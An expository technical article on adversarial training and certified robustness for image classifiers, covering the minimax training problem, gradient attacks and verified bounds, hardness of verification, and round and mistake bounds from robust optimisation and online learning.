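# Finite-time guarantees of adversarial training and the accuracy cost of certified robustness

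## The training problem and three kinds of guarantee

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. In each round, an attack searches for changes that raise the classifier's loss, and a training step then adjusts the classifier on the changed inputs. This leaves open how many rounds it takes to make the classifier robust, and whether any number is enough. Certified training has the same aim, but instead of searching for changes, it computes a bound on the loss over every allowed change and trains the classifier to lower that bound. It produces networks whose robustness a program can prove, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that these networks generally do far worse on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained ones.

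Both methods respond to a discovery reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation routine to search for very small changes to correctly classified images that would make a network label them differently. They found such changes for every image they tried, with every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The changes were hard to see. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation left none correctly classified. Other networks also misclassified some of these adversarial examples, including networks trained on a separate training set.

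### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that has become standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as an image written as a list of d numbers, and y is its correct label. The pairs (x, y) are drawn from a probability distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over D. The vector θ holds the classifier's parameters. The loss L grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The perturbation set S contains the changes δ that an attacker may add to x. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst allowed change, and its average over D is the robust loss. D is unknown in practice,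 so training uses the average over a finite set of examples.

The maximum in the training problem matters because training on random noise instead can give little protection against attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one digit classifier on adversarial examples and others on random noise of the same size. Under a simple attack, the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the digits, while the noise-trained networks misclassified 86% and 90%, about as many as a network with no such training. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out across the pixels, whereas an attack chooses its changes so that their effects add up.

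The perturbation set is usually a norm ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ ball contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value, so each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball contains every δ whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε.

A common ℓ∞ radius is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with that number divided by 255. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets an attack change every colour value by up to 8 steps, for example from 120 to anything between 112 and 128. Values near 0 or 255 have less room because they must stay within the scale. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8 steps gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes that perturbation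 but allows a change of about 127 steps in a single value, or of 2.3 steps in all of them at once, so robustness in one norm at one radius is a different property from robustness in another.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivated the ℓ∞ ball by sensor precision. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. The conventional radius of 8/255 is eight times that limit and rests instead on the assumption that no change of this size alters the right answer.

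### Attacks from below, bounds from above

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the inner maximum has a formula. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. One step along the sign of the gradient finds this perturbation exactly. With ε = 0.25, this step raised the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression from 1.6% to 99% in telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

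A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and one step need not land on any of them. The standard tool is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. It starts somewhere in the ball, often at a random point, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, α is the step size, and Π projects back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, projecting just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Adversarial training runs this attack on a batch of examples, then takes an ordinary gradient step on θ at the points the attack found, a shortcut that Danskin's theorem on differentiating a maximum justifies under certain conditions. That is one round.

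The evidence that PGD finds the worst point is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar losses and no outliers. They took this as evidence that the inner problem is tractable for gradient methods. They also conceded that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods do not find, and no number of restarts can rule that out.

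Certified training comes at the maximum from the other side. A verification method computes, for each wrong label, a number that the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one can never fall below anywhere in the ball. The loss calculated from those pessimistic margins is the verified loss. Every attack gives a lower estimate of the true maximum, because the attack's point is one of the candidates, and every sound bound gives an upper one:

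attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

A toy network with one input and two hidden units shows both gaps. Let the margin of the correct label over the wrong one be

m(δ) = 1.2 − max(0, δ) − 0.5·max(0, −δ)

with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the loss be ln(1 + e^−m). A gradient attack that starts at δ = −0.2 moves left until it reaches the edge at −1, where the margin is 0.7 and the loss 0.40. The true worst point is at the other edge, δ = 1, with margin 0.2 and loss 0.60. Now take a bound that considers each hidden unit on its own, as interval bound propagation does. Each max(…) term can reach 1, so the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the verified loss is 0.85. The two units can never reach 1 together, but the bound ignores that.

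This classifier is robust, since its margin never drops below 0.2, but the bound fails to prove it. If we lower the constant from 1.2 to 0.9, the classifier is wrong at δ = 1, where its margin is −0.1, but the attack misses this because it still stops at a point where the margin is 0.4.

A low training loss limits how many examples can be vulnerable only if it does not underestimate the robust loss. If a classifier errs anywhere in an example's perturbation set, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half there, so the example's worst-case cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An average robust loss of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10% of the examples are vulnerable. The same bound holds for a verified loss of 0.07, because the verified loss is never below the robust loss, but not for an attack loss of 0.07, which may be low because the attack was weak.

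### The same chain for accuracies

Published results usually report accuracies, and for them the order turns round. On a fixed test set, with one norm and one radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

In an invented test of 100 images, a classifier labels 80 correctly. An attack changes the labels of 18 of those, and a verifier certifies 55 of the remaining 62. Clean accuracy is then 80%, empirical robust accuracy 62% and certified accuracy 55%. No allowed attack can change the labels of the 55 certified images, and the 18 that the attack changed are not robust. The other 7 are undecided because the attack failed to change their labels and the verifier failed to prove them robust. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 55% and 62%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound and a tighter verifier can raise the lower bound, without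 any change to the classifier.

### Why exact checking is hard

A program that settled every case exactly would resolve the seven undecided images. Such programs exist for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a violating input or show that there is none. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver that avoids splitting many of the units into on and off cases. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have too many patterns (up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰) to check one by one.

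Katz and colleagues also claimed that this kind of verification is NP-complete. This means that a yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that an efficient method for finding the answer would give one for every other problem whose yes answers can be checked this way. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in their proof and showed that the short evidence is the on/off pattern.

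The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true/false variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs per variable compute the input's distance from ½, which reaches ½ only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. One more ReLU per clause subtracts a penalty if the clause fails. The output can reach n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies every clause, so a fast way to decide whether it does would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The network needs only one hidden layer, and the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½.

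Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete. Deciding that none exists, which a certificate requires, is the complementary problem and is therefore co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2024) also shows in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*. The shorthand "robustness is NP-complete" covers both results. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that the maximisation inside the training problem, which computes the worst-case loss over a box, is also NP-hard for a large class of ReLU networks.

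Most of the obvious ways to make verification easier do not work. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also show that, under standard complexity assumptions, verification remains intractable when inputs have few dimensions. Disturbing delicately balanced weights with random noise does not make exact verification easy either, if the verifier must handle every starting network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds small random noise to every weight of a network built from a logic puzzle and shows that, with overwhelming probability, the right answer does not change.

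These theorems concern worst cases and do not show that typical trained networks are hard to check. On small networks, at least, attacks come close to the exact answer. In Marro and Lombardi's 2023 experiments, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by 2 to 5% on average. This result is reassuring only for networks where the exact distance is available for comparison, which excludes most networks of interest.

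### Three guarantees

"Provably robust" can describe a trained model's behavior on one input, its behavior on unseen inputs, or a training procedure, and the evidence differs for each.

A certificate applies to one trained model and one input. A sound computation on the model's actual weights establishes it, regardless of how the model was trained. It does not carry over to different weights or a larger ball. A failed attack is not a certificate, even after thousands of restarts. A deployed system could run a verifier on each new image, but without the true label, the result would show only that the prediction is constant across the ball, not that it is correct.

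A guarantee about unseen inputs is statistical. It needs either a theorem that bounds robust loss on the distribution D using robust loss on the training examples, or a held-out test set with an error margin. If the 100 images in the invented example are independent draws from D and played no part in training or tuning, 55 certificates imply, by Hoeffding's inequality and with 95% confidence, that the model is both correct and robust on at least about 43% of inputs from D. With 5,500 certificates out of 10,000 images, this lower limit rises to nearly 54%. The empirical figure of 62% supports no such limit at any sample size, because more images reduce the sampling error but don't reveal the adversarial examples the attack missed. Neither calculation applies if the model is used on images from a distribution other than D.

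A finite-round guarantee is a claim about the training procedure that holds before anyone runs it. Only a proof can establish it, because a falling training curve shows only what happened in one run. A typical guarantee would be that after T rounds the robust loss is within 1/√T of the smallest value any parameters could achieve, so after 10,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.01. But if that smallest value is 0.9, the classifier may still be vulnerable on every example even though the theorem is true. The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions about the model, the data and the attack, and a guarantee about the training set does not yet cover new inputs.

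Those assumptions have to be strong. Marro and Lombardi show that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust, even on a single input, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that complexity theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. If that belief is correct, no training procedure with a polynomial number of rounds can always find robust parameters where they exist, even with a perfect attack in every round. A finite-round guarantee therefore has to assume something about the model as well as the attack.

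## Robust optimisation when the worst case can be found

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation that looks for solutions that stay acceptable when a problem's data vary within a known set. Its methods go back to the 1950s, and several follow the same loop as adversarial training: solve the problem, find the data that hurt the solution most, and solve again. There are proofs that bound the number of rounds in this loop.

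The task is to choose parameters θ, a list of n numbers, so that

$$f_i(\theta,\delta)\le 0\quad\text{for every }\delta\in S\text{ and every }i=1,\dots,m$$

For a classifier, f_i(θ, δ) can be the loss on training example i under the perturbation δ, minus a target level. Parameters that satisfy every constraint then keep each example's loss below the target under every allowed perturbation. Since ε already stands for the radius of the perturbation set, γ will stand for the accuracy of a solution. The parameters θ are robust to within γ if no allowed perturbation raises any f_i above γ.

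### Adding every worst case to a list

The most direct method keeps a list of attacks and never removes any. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, start the list with only the unperturbed data. In each round, a solver finds the best θ for the perturbations on the list. For each constraint, a worst-case oracle then finds the perturbation in S that violates it most. If no violation exceeds γ, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the new perturbations to the list and starts another round.

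A linear classifier with two weights illustrates the method. Let each weight lie between −1 and 1, let the input be x = (1, 0.2), and let an attacker shift each input value by up to 0.5. The aim is to choose the weights θ that maximise the worst margin θ·(x + δ) over all allowed shifts δ.

| Round | Perturbation added before the round | Best θ for the list | Smallest margin on the list | True worst margin |
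|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier gets worse in round 2, when the solver makes the second weight negative. This works well against the one attack on the list but leaves the classifier open to the opposite one. The classifier improves in round 3, when the solver sets the weight to zero. Zero is the right value because a shift of 0.5 can reverse the sign of an input value of 0.2. The margin on the list is always an upper limit on the margin any classifier can achieve against the whole of S, so the classifier is optimal once the last two columns agree.

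The bound on the number of rounds comes from counting how many solutions fit into a limited space. Suppose the method has not stopped after round k, because θ_k exceeds a constraint by more than γ at some perturbation δ_k. Every later solution θ_j satisfies that constraint at δ_k, since δ_k is now on the list. The constraint's value therefore differs by more than γ between θ_k and θ_j. If moving θ by a distance r changes a constraint by at most G·r, the two solutions lie more than γ/G apart. Balls of radius γ/2G around the solutions then do not overlap. If all the solutions lie in a ball of radius R, the small balls all fit into one of radius R + γ/2G, and a comparison of volumes gives

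$$\text{number of rounds}\le\Big(1+\frac{2RG}{\gamma}\Big)^{n}$$

Mutapcic and Boyd omit the factor of 2 from the bound because their proof uses the diameter of each small ball as its radius. In one dimension with R = G = 1 and γ = 0.1, their formula gives 11, but an interval of length 2 has room for 20 points that are all more than 0.1 apart. The error doesn't change the form of the bound, (1 + O(1/γ))ⁿ, but it makes the value too small. With ten parameters and the same R, G and γ, the printed bound is 11¹⁰, about 26 billion rounds, and the corrected one is 21¹⁰, about 17 trillion.

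In practice the method stops far sooner. Mutapcic and Boyd designed an array of 40 antennas that should suppress signals from unwanted directions even if each antenna is slightly out of place. The method reached a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20 rounds. The design has 80 real parameters, since each antenna's weight is a complex number, so even with RG = 1 the bound would exceed 10³²⁰ rounds. The robust design did worse when every antenna was exactly in place. Its largest gain in an unwanted direction was then 0.205, against 0.0026 for a design made without allowing for placement errors. However, no allowed misplacement raised the robust design's gain in those directions above 0.212.

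The counting argument requires an exact worst-case oracle but not convexity, which Mutapcic and Boyd need only to make the solver's task tractable. An approximate oracle underestimates the violation, so the method can stop too early with a solution that only appears robust. For box-shaped sets, Mutapcic and Boyd suggest an approximate oracle that takes little compute and has the same form as Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack.

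### An attacker with low regret

The solver's problem grows in every round as attacks are added to the list, but dropping the old attacks is not safe. Suppose that in the example each classifier is optimised against only the latest attack, and each attack against only the latest classifier. The weights then alternate forever between (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose worst margins are 0.2 and −0.2. The average of these two classifiers, (1, 0), happens to be the robust optimum. But if the second weight can go up to 2, the weights alternate between (1, 2) and (1, −1), and their average, (1, 0.5), has a worst margin of only 0.35.

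*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) makes averaging reliable by having the attacker take one small gradient step per round instead of jumping to the worst perturbation. The solver handles only the current perturbations, so the problem it solves never grows.

The method needs f_i to be convex in θ and concave in δ, and S to be convex. A function is convex if its value at an average of two points is never above the average of its values there, and concave if it is never below. Let D be the diameter of S, the largest Euclidean distance between two of its points (not the data distribution, which plays no part here). Let G now limit the length of the gradient of f_i with respect to δ. The method runs for T = G²D²/γ² rounds, rounded up, with step size η = D/(G√T). In round t,

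1. for each constraint, the attacker moves the previous perturbation by η times the gradient of f_i and projects the result back into S, which gives δ_iᵗ;
2. the solver returns a θᵗ with f_i(θᵗ, δ_iᵗ) ≤ γ for every i, or proves that no θ brings every f_i(θ, δ_iᵗ) to 0 or below.

After the last round, the method returns θ̄, the average of all the θᵗ. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that either θ̄ is robust to within 2γ or the method has correctly found that the robust problem has no solution.

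The second outcome needs little proof. If no θ satisfies the constraints at one allowed choice of perturbations, no θ can satisfy them at all choices. So suppose the solver succeeds in every round. For each constraint, writing f for f_i and δᵗ for δ_iᵗ, its success gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta^t,\delta^t)\le\gamma\qquad(1)$$

This covers only the perturbations that the attacker happened to use. To cover the rest, compare them with a single perturbation δ* that the attacker could have used in every round. The attacker's regret is the gap between the average of f at the best such δ* and the average in (1). Online gradient descent, a method due to Zinkevich, keeps this gap small. Let g_t be the gradient at (θᵗ, δᵗ). Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of the set, so

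$$\|\delta^{t+1}-\delta^*\|^2\le\|\delta^t-\delta^*\|^2+2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\delta^t-\delta^*)+\eta^2G^2$$

Because f is concave in δ, it lies below its tangent, which means that f(θᵗ, δ*) − f(θᵗ, δᵗ) ≤ g_t·(δ* − δᵗ). Rearranging the previous line to bound that product gives

$$f(\theta^t,\delta^*)-f(\theta^t,\delta^t)\le\frac{\|\delta^t-\delta^*\|^2-\|\delta^{t+1}-\delta^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

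Summed over all rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, and the first is at most D². The total is at most D²/2η + ηG²T/2, which equals GD√T for the chosen step size. Dividing by T, and using T ≥ G²D²/γ²,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta^t,\delta^*)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta^t,\delta^t)+\frac{GD}{\sqrt T}\le\gamma+\gamma\qquad(2)$$

Since f is convex in θ, f(θ̄, δ*) is at most the average on the left of (2), and hence at most 2γ. Because δ* was an arbitrary point of S, this bound also holds for the worst point in S.

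One γ in the result comes from the solver's error and the other from the attacker's regret. With an exact solver, θ̄ is robust to within γ.

In the two-weight example, take f(θ, δ) = 0.5 − θ·(x + δ), so that the constraint requires a margin of 0.5. Here G = √2 and D = √2, so γ = 0.1 requires 400 rounds with steps of 0.05. Start the attacker at δ = (0, 0), and let the solver always pick the θ with the largest margin. The first entry of δ falls to −0.5 and stays there. The second falls to about −0.2, where the second input value is zero, and then moves back and forth, because the solver picks a second weight of 1 when that value is positive and −1 when it is negative. The steps up and down nearly cancel, and so do the weights that caused them, so θ averages about (1, 0.01) over the 400 rounds. The worst margin of this average θ is above 0.49, better than the guaranteed 0.4.

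For G = 1, D = 2 and γ = 0.1, the theorem also gives 400 rounds, whatever the number of parameters, while the printed cutting-set bound gives 26 billion for ten parameters. If the solver may be off by 0.1, 400 rounds guarantee robustness only to within 0.2, and reaching 0.1 takes 1,600. The two bounds rest on different assumptions. The cutting-set bound requires an exact worst-case attack but not convexity, and its constants describe the parameter space. The theorem of Ben-Tal and colleagues requires only a gradient step from the attacker, but f must be convex in θ and concave in δ. Because its constants describe the perturbation set, D is about 3.5 for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on a colour image with 3,072 values, and about 1,210 rounds suffice when G = 1 and γ = 0.1.

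A randomised variant by Ben-Tal and colleagues allows S to be non-convex, but it requires f to be linear in δ and needs a procedure that maximises any linear function over S to within γ. In each round, the attacker sums the gradients from all rounds so far, adds random noise, and runs the procedure on the result. The method needs on the order of (DG + F)F/γ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where F is a limit on the size of f, and D and G are now measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). The average is robust to within 4γ, with a failure probability that the user chooses. For one constraint, F = 1, DG = 2, γ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit formula gives about 9,600 rounds.

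In each round, adversarial training takes a gradient step on θ instead of solving a whole problem. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, show that under the same convexity and concavity assumptions, the number of rounds is still of order 1/γ² when θ and δ both move by gradient steps. They also combine gradient steps on θ with a worst-case oracle, and the proof for that combination does not use concavity in δ. This combination allows a fairer comparison with cutting sets, since both methods call the same oracle and the constants have the same meaning. With R = G = 1 and γ = 0.1, applying the regret inequality to θ instead of δ gives 400 rounds. The corrected cutting-set bound for ten parameters is 17 trillion, and the whole difference is due to convexity in θ.

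Stronger assumptions reduce the number of rounds further. *Exploiting Problem Structure in Optimization under Uncertainty via Online Convex Optimization* (2016), by the same two authors, obtains an error of order 1/T after T rounds, instead of 1/√T, if the functions curve strongly enough or their gradients change smoothly. Ten times the accuracy then requires ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many.

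### Where a neural network breaks the proof

Each step of Ben-Tal and colleagues' proof uses a premise that neural networks violate.

The last step replaces the average of the losses with the loss at the average parameters, which requires the loss to be convex in θ. This step can fail for neural networks. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere. Without convexity, the proof still bounds the average loss of the T networks under any fixed perturbation, but not the loss of the single network with their average weights.

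The regret bound requires concavity in δ. Even the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier fails this condition, because it is convex in δ, but one can constrain the margin instead, as in the example above. Constraining the margin does not solve this problem for a network. In the toy network from the previous section, the gradient attack stops at a margin of 0.7, although δ = 1 would reduce it to 0.2. As long as the network stays the same, the regret settles at 0.5 per round, and more rounds do not reduce it.

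The remaining difficulty is the solver. If gradient training brings the loss on the current perturbations below the target, the result can be checked, and inequality (1) holds. If it does not, suitable parameters may still exist. A solver in Ben-Tal and colleagues' sense that finds no suitable parameters must prove that none exist, and a failed training run does not prove this.

The cutting-set bound still holds without convexity, but it is not useful in practice. Each round requires finding a globally optimal network for the current list and then an exact worst-case attack on it, and both problems are NP-hard in general. Even if both could be solved instantly, the bound for a network with a million parameters at RG = 1 and γ = 0.1 has more than 1.3 million digits.

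### Training against a finite list of corruptions

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, do not require convexity in the parameters. They replace the perturbation set with a finite list of m corruptions, such as a grey background or a horizontally squeezed image. The average loss of network θ on data with corruption i is L_i(θ), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also assume a training oracle that, given any weighting of the m corruptions, returns a network whose weighted loss is at most c times the smallest possible, for some fixed c ≥ 1.

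The attacker keeps a weight for each corruption. After each round, the weight of corruption i grows by a factor that is exponential in the loss it just caused, and the oracle trains a new network on the new weighting. After T rounds, the networks θ₁, …, θ_T satisfy

$$\max_{i}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_i(\theta_t)\le c\,\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}$$

where τ is the smallest worst-case loss that any single network can achieve. The proof has the same two ingredients as before. The exponential weights keep the attacker's regret below the square root, and the oracle keeps the average loss on the attacker's weightings below cτ. There is no final step from an average of losses to an average of parameters. For four corruptions, 278 rounds bring the square root below 0.1, where each round means training a network.

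The guarantee therefore applies to a random draw from the T networks, with the corruption fixed before the draw. An attacker who sees the draw can do more damage. Suppose one network fails completely on grey backgrounds and another on squeezed images, and each handles the other corruption perfectly. Choosing between them at random gives an expected loss of ½ on either corruption, but an attacker who knows which network was chosen can always cause a loss of 1.

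An ensemble avoids the randomness by averaging the predicted probabilities of all T networks. Cross-entropy is convex in these probabilities, though not in the weights, so the ensemble's loss under each corruption is at most the average of the networks' losses, and the same bound holds for the ensemble. However, a user must store and run all T networks.

Chen and colleagues prove that some such compromise is unavoidable in general. Finding a single solution close to the best worst case is NP-hard, even with a perfect oracle and a short list of linear losses. The oracle is useless in their construction because every weighting of the losses has an obvious best answer, which puts all the damage on the loss with the lowest weight and is therefore very poor in the worst case. A good worst-case answer exists only if one can pick k sets from a given collection so that no two overlap, and deciding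 whether this is possible is NP-hard.

Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It covered four lists of corruptions, each with four entries, one of which was the unaltered images. The table gives the cross-entropy under the worst corruption on each list after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would give a cross-entropy of 2.30.

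| List of corruptions | Equal weights, average over networks | Adapted weights, average over networks | Adapted weights, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 2.06 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 1.74 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Random pixel noise | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

Adapting the weights helped most where the corruptions differ most, and hardly at all for pixel noise. The ensemble gained far more, but averaging predictions might also have helped the networks trained with equal weights. The first two columns are therefore a better measure of what the attacker's weighting adds. The theorem also does not fully cover the experiment, because cross-entropy is unbounded and nobody has shown that gradient training meets the oracle's condition.

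None of these corruptions is adversarial in the sense of the norm balls. Listing the corners of the ℓ∞ ball as corruptions would be infeasible, because an image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² of them and the attacker would have to update a weight for each one in every round. About 426,000 rounds would suffice for an error of 0.1, since the bound depends on m only through its logarithm. Even then, the list would cover only attacks that change every image in the same way and change every value by the full amount. Chen and colleagues also extend their theorem to infinite sets of losses, but the extension assumes that the loss is concave in whatever the attacker controls, which does not hold for neural networks.

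### Random perturbations instead of attacks

Sampling avoids the need for a worst-case oracle. Calafiore and Campi's method, often called the scenario approach, draws N perturbations at random, imposes the constraints only at those, and solves the resulting problem once. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan note that the number of draws needed for a given guarantee grows linearly with the number of parameters.

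To see why, suppose we draw N + 1 perturbations independently, set one aside at random, and solve the problem using the other N. In a convex problem with n parameters and a unique solution, at most n constraints determine the solution, and removing any other constraint leaves it unchanged. The perturbation set aside can therefore violate the solution only if it is one of the at most n that determine the solution for the full set. This happens with probability at most n/(N + 1), so the average probability that a new random perturbation violates the solution is also at most n/(N + 1). With ten parameters, 999 draws reduce this bound to 1%. By Markov's inequality, 19,999 draws are enough to be 95% sure that the probability is below 1% for the particular solution obtained. With a million parameters, even the 1% average takes about 100 million draws, and the argument does not apply to a network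 anyway because the problem is not convex.

The sampling bound limits the probability of a violation, but it doesn't limit the violation's size or rule it out. In high dimensions, the worst case can be far larger than a typical random perturbation would suggest. For a linear classifier on 3,072 input values, all with the same weight w, the worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε moves every value by ε in the same direction and shifts the score by 3,072wε. If each value instead moves by an independent random amount, uniform between −ε and ε, each term has variance w²ε²/3. The total shift then has a standard deviation of wε√(3,072/3) = 32wε, so the worst case is 96 standard deviations from the mean.

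Suppose the classifier's margin on some image is a fifth of the worst shift. With ε = 8/255, an attacker needs to change each value by just over 1.6 of the 8 allowed steps. For a random perturbation drawn from the whole ball, a shift that large is 19.2 standard deviations from the mean, and by Hoeffding's inequality its probability is below 10⁻²⁶. No feasible number of random samples would reveal that the image is vulnerable.

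Some uses require only that failure be unlikely. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still gives the correct label after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. It suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured it for 229 models alongside their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they compared several ways of training the same 18-layer network. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03 (about 8/255), a conventionally trained network was correct 97.6% of the time, and one trained on such noise was correct 99.1% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, both were 0% accurate. Adversarial training with PGD raised these figures to 99.6% under noise and 46.3% under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 94.9%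 for conventional training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate training methods for it may have little practical use. But their noise scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying these scores by clean accuracy gives shares of all test images. At the radius of the usual attacks, the shares are 92.6% for conventional training, 93.3% for training on noise and 83.5% for adversarial training. At four times that radius, adversarial training leads with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for training on noise and 44.6% for conventional training. Adversarial training therefore helps against strong random noise, but at the usual attack radius its loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain.

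## How many successful attacks before a learner is robust

The bounds in the previous section use the shape of the loss to limit the number of rounds, and most of them require the loss to be convex. Another kind of bound limits the number of successful attacks, meaning perturbed inputs that the current classifier labels wrongly, without using the loss. Each successful attack exposes a mistake, and the theory of online learning gives conditions under which a learner that updates after its mistakes makes only finitely many.

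### The perceptron

The perceptron is a rule from the 1950s for training a linear classifier. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·z for an input z, where w is a vector of weights. The weights start at zero and change only when an attack finds a perturbed input z with y(w·z) ≤ 0. The rule then replaces w with w + yz.

Let γ now stand for a positive margin, and suppose that some linear classifier labels every perturbed input correctly by at least that margin. This means that a vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·z) ≥ γ for every allowed version z of every example. Suppose also that no perturbed input is longer than R. Then at most (R/γ)² attacks can succeed.

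To see why, consider w after k successful attacks. Each update added y(u·z), which is at least γ, to u·w. Each update also changed the squared length of w by 2y(w·z) + ‖z‖². The first of these terms is never positive, because the attack succeeded, so the squared length grew by at most R² each time. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w, and therefore

$$k\gamma\ \le\ u\cdot w\ \le\ \|w\|\ \le\ R\sqrt{k},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k\le\Big(\frac{R}{\gamma}\Big)^2$$

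With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, at most 100 attacks can succeed, no matter how many examples there are or how many values each input has. Each attack only has to find a misclassified point, not the worst one.

The bound can be loose. In the two-weight example of the previous section, with input (1, 0.2) and shifts of up to 0.5 in each value, the largest possible margin is 0.5 and the longest perturbed input has length 1.66, so the bound is 10 successful attacks. The perceptron is robust after one, whichever perturbation the attacker picks.

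A larger perturbation set shrinks the margin. If the unperturbed inputs have margin 0.3 and the attacker can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2, a margin of at least 0.1 remains. With R still 1, the bound is 100 at that radius and 10,000 at a radius of 0.29. At 0.3 there may be no margin left, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

### Mistakes in general classes

Let H be any class of binary classifiers, not necessarily linear. An online learner receives one input at a time, predicts its label, and then sees the true label. Its mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of inputs if some classifier in H labels every input correctly.

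If H is finite, the learner can predict by majority vote among the classifiers that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a class of 1,024 classifiers allows at most 10 mistakes. This argument gives no finite bound for infinite classes, so theorists use two other measures of size.

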